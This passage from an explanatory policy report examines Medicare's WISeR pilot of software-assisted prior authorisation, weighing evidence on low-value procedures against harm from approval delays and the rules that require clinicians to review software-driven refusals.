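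That evidence is strong for some of them. Washing out an arthritic knee and trimming a worn meniscus have both done no better than sham operations, and Medicare stopped covering washouts for osteoarthritis in 2004. Two trials published in 2009, led by Rachelle Buchbinder and David Kallmes, found that injecting cement into a fractured spinal bone relieved pain no better than a sham procedure. The argument about skin substitutes is mainly about money. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that spending on them rose by nearly 700% in two years. Wounds cannot have become that much more common, so overuse, higher prices or fraud must explain most of the rise.

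Prior authorisation has also worked in traditional Medicare on a smaller scale. After CMS introduced it for five types of outpatient procedure, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, CMS reported that half-yearly spending on them fell by almost a third, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later. When CMS required it for regular non-emergency ambulance journeys, an evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

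These results support prior authorisation more than they support WISeR. Medicare's ordinary contractors did the reviews in the earlier programmes, and they are paid their costs rather than a share of the savings. CMS could therefore reduce wasteful procedures without paying anyone for each refusal.

### The case against this way of doing it

The strongest objection is that patients who should have had the procedure were made to wait. In the Texas figures, about five requests ended in approval for each one that ended in refusal. If approval takes a few hours, the delay is minor compared with the benefit of preventing a needless operation, but if it takes three weeks, five people may spend those weeks in pain for each procedure avoided.

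Delays can matter for patients with spinal fractures. William Clark and colleagues (2016) tested cement injections in 120 people who had severe pain from a fracture less than six weeks old. After two weeks, 44% of those treated had only mild pain, compared with 21% after a sham procedure. A later Dutch trial, which included slightly older fractures, found no such benefit, so it remains unclear whether early treatment helps. But if the procedure works only in the first weeks, a patient who waits four to eight weeks for approval may get it too late. In the records that EFF released, one Ohio clinician described three patients crying at the bedside while they waited for an answer about this procedure.

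Complaints like this come from people who object to the programme, some of whom earn money from the procedures. The complaints can't show how common such harm is. The companies' quality scores can't either, because they currently measure accuracy and speed rather than what happens to patients. CMS plans to monitor outcomes that will matter more than the number of refusals: hospital stays, emergency visits, deaths, and whether patients who are denied one pain treatment end up with surgery or more painkillers instead.

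The risk would grow if WISeR covered treatments that are more urgent. A planning document from June 2025 listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Wrongly refusing to pay for a knee washout does little harm, but delaying cancer treatment by two weeks could do a great deal.

### The human who signs the refusal

Several sets of rules require a person to take part in a refusal:

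| Rule | Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| WISeR | Covered procedures in traditional Medicare in six states | A clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, but software may approve alone |
| Federal Medicare Advantage rules | Private insurers that provide Medicare cover | A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it |
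| California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025 | Health plans and insurers that the state regulates | Only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on medical grounds |

CMS told Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024 that they may use algorithms, but must base decisions on the individual patient's history, notes and doctor's recommendations. California's SB 1120 similarly forbids software from relying only on data about other people, but the state is not part of WISeR and the law does not cover traditional Medicare. Three of the six WISeR states (Arizona, Texas and Washington) also bar insurers from letting AI alone refuse care, according to Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*.

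Letting software approve but not refuse is sensible, because a wrongful refusal can leave a patient without treatment. After a wrongful approval, the patient and doctor still decide whether to go ahead, as before. The rule also makes approving cheaper for the company than refusing, which partly offsets what it is paid for refusals.

But none of these rules sets a minimum time for the review, and a reviewer can sign a refusal with little thought. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. Reviewers who do read the records may still defer to the software, as radiologists did when given wrong suggestions about mammograms.

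Little is known about how often WISeR's reviewers overrule the software. In Texas, physicians later approved 22 of every 38 requests (58%) that the company did not approve at first. If the software made the first decision, the reviewers were clearly not just signing off on it. But the summaries of these figures don't show whether the approvals came from the compulsory review before a refusal or from a second look after the doctor had resubmitted with more evidence. In Washington, Virtix refused most requests, which could be due to strict software, strict reviewers or incomplete paperwork.

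CMS could test whether knowing the software's result influences the clinicians who review requests. It could take a sample of requests that the software had not approved and give each one to two clinicians, only one of whom knew the result. If the clinicians who knew it refused more often, the human review would be providing less protection than the rules assume. CMS could also have independent specialists check a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, since the companies keep their payment for those.
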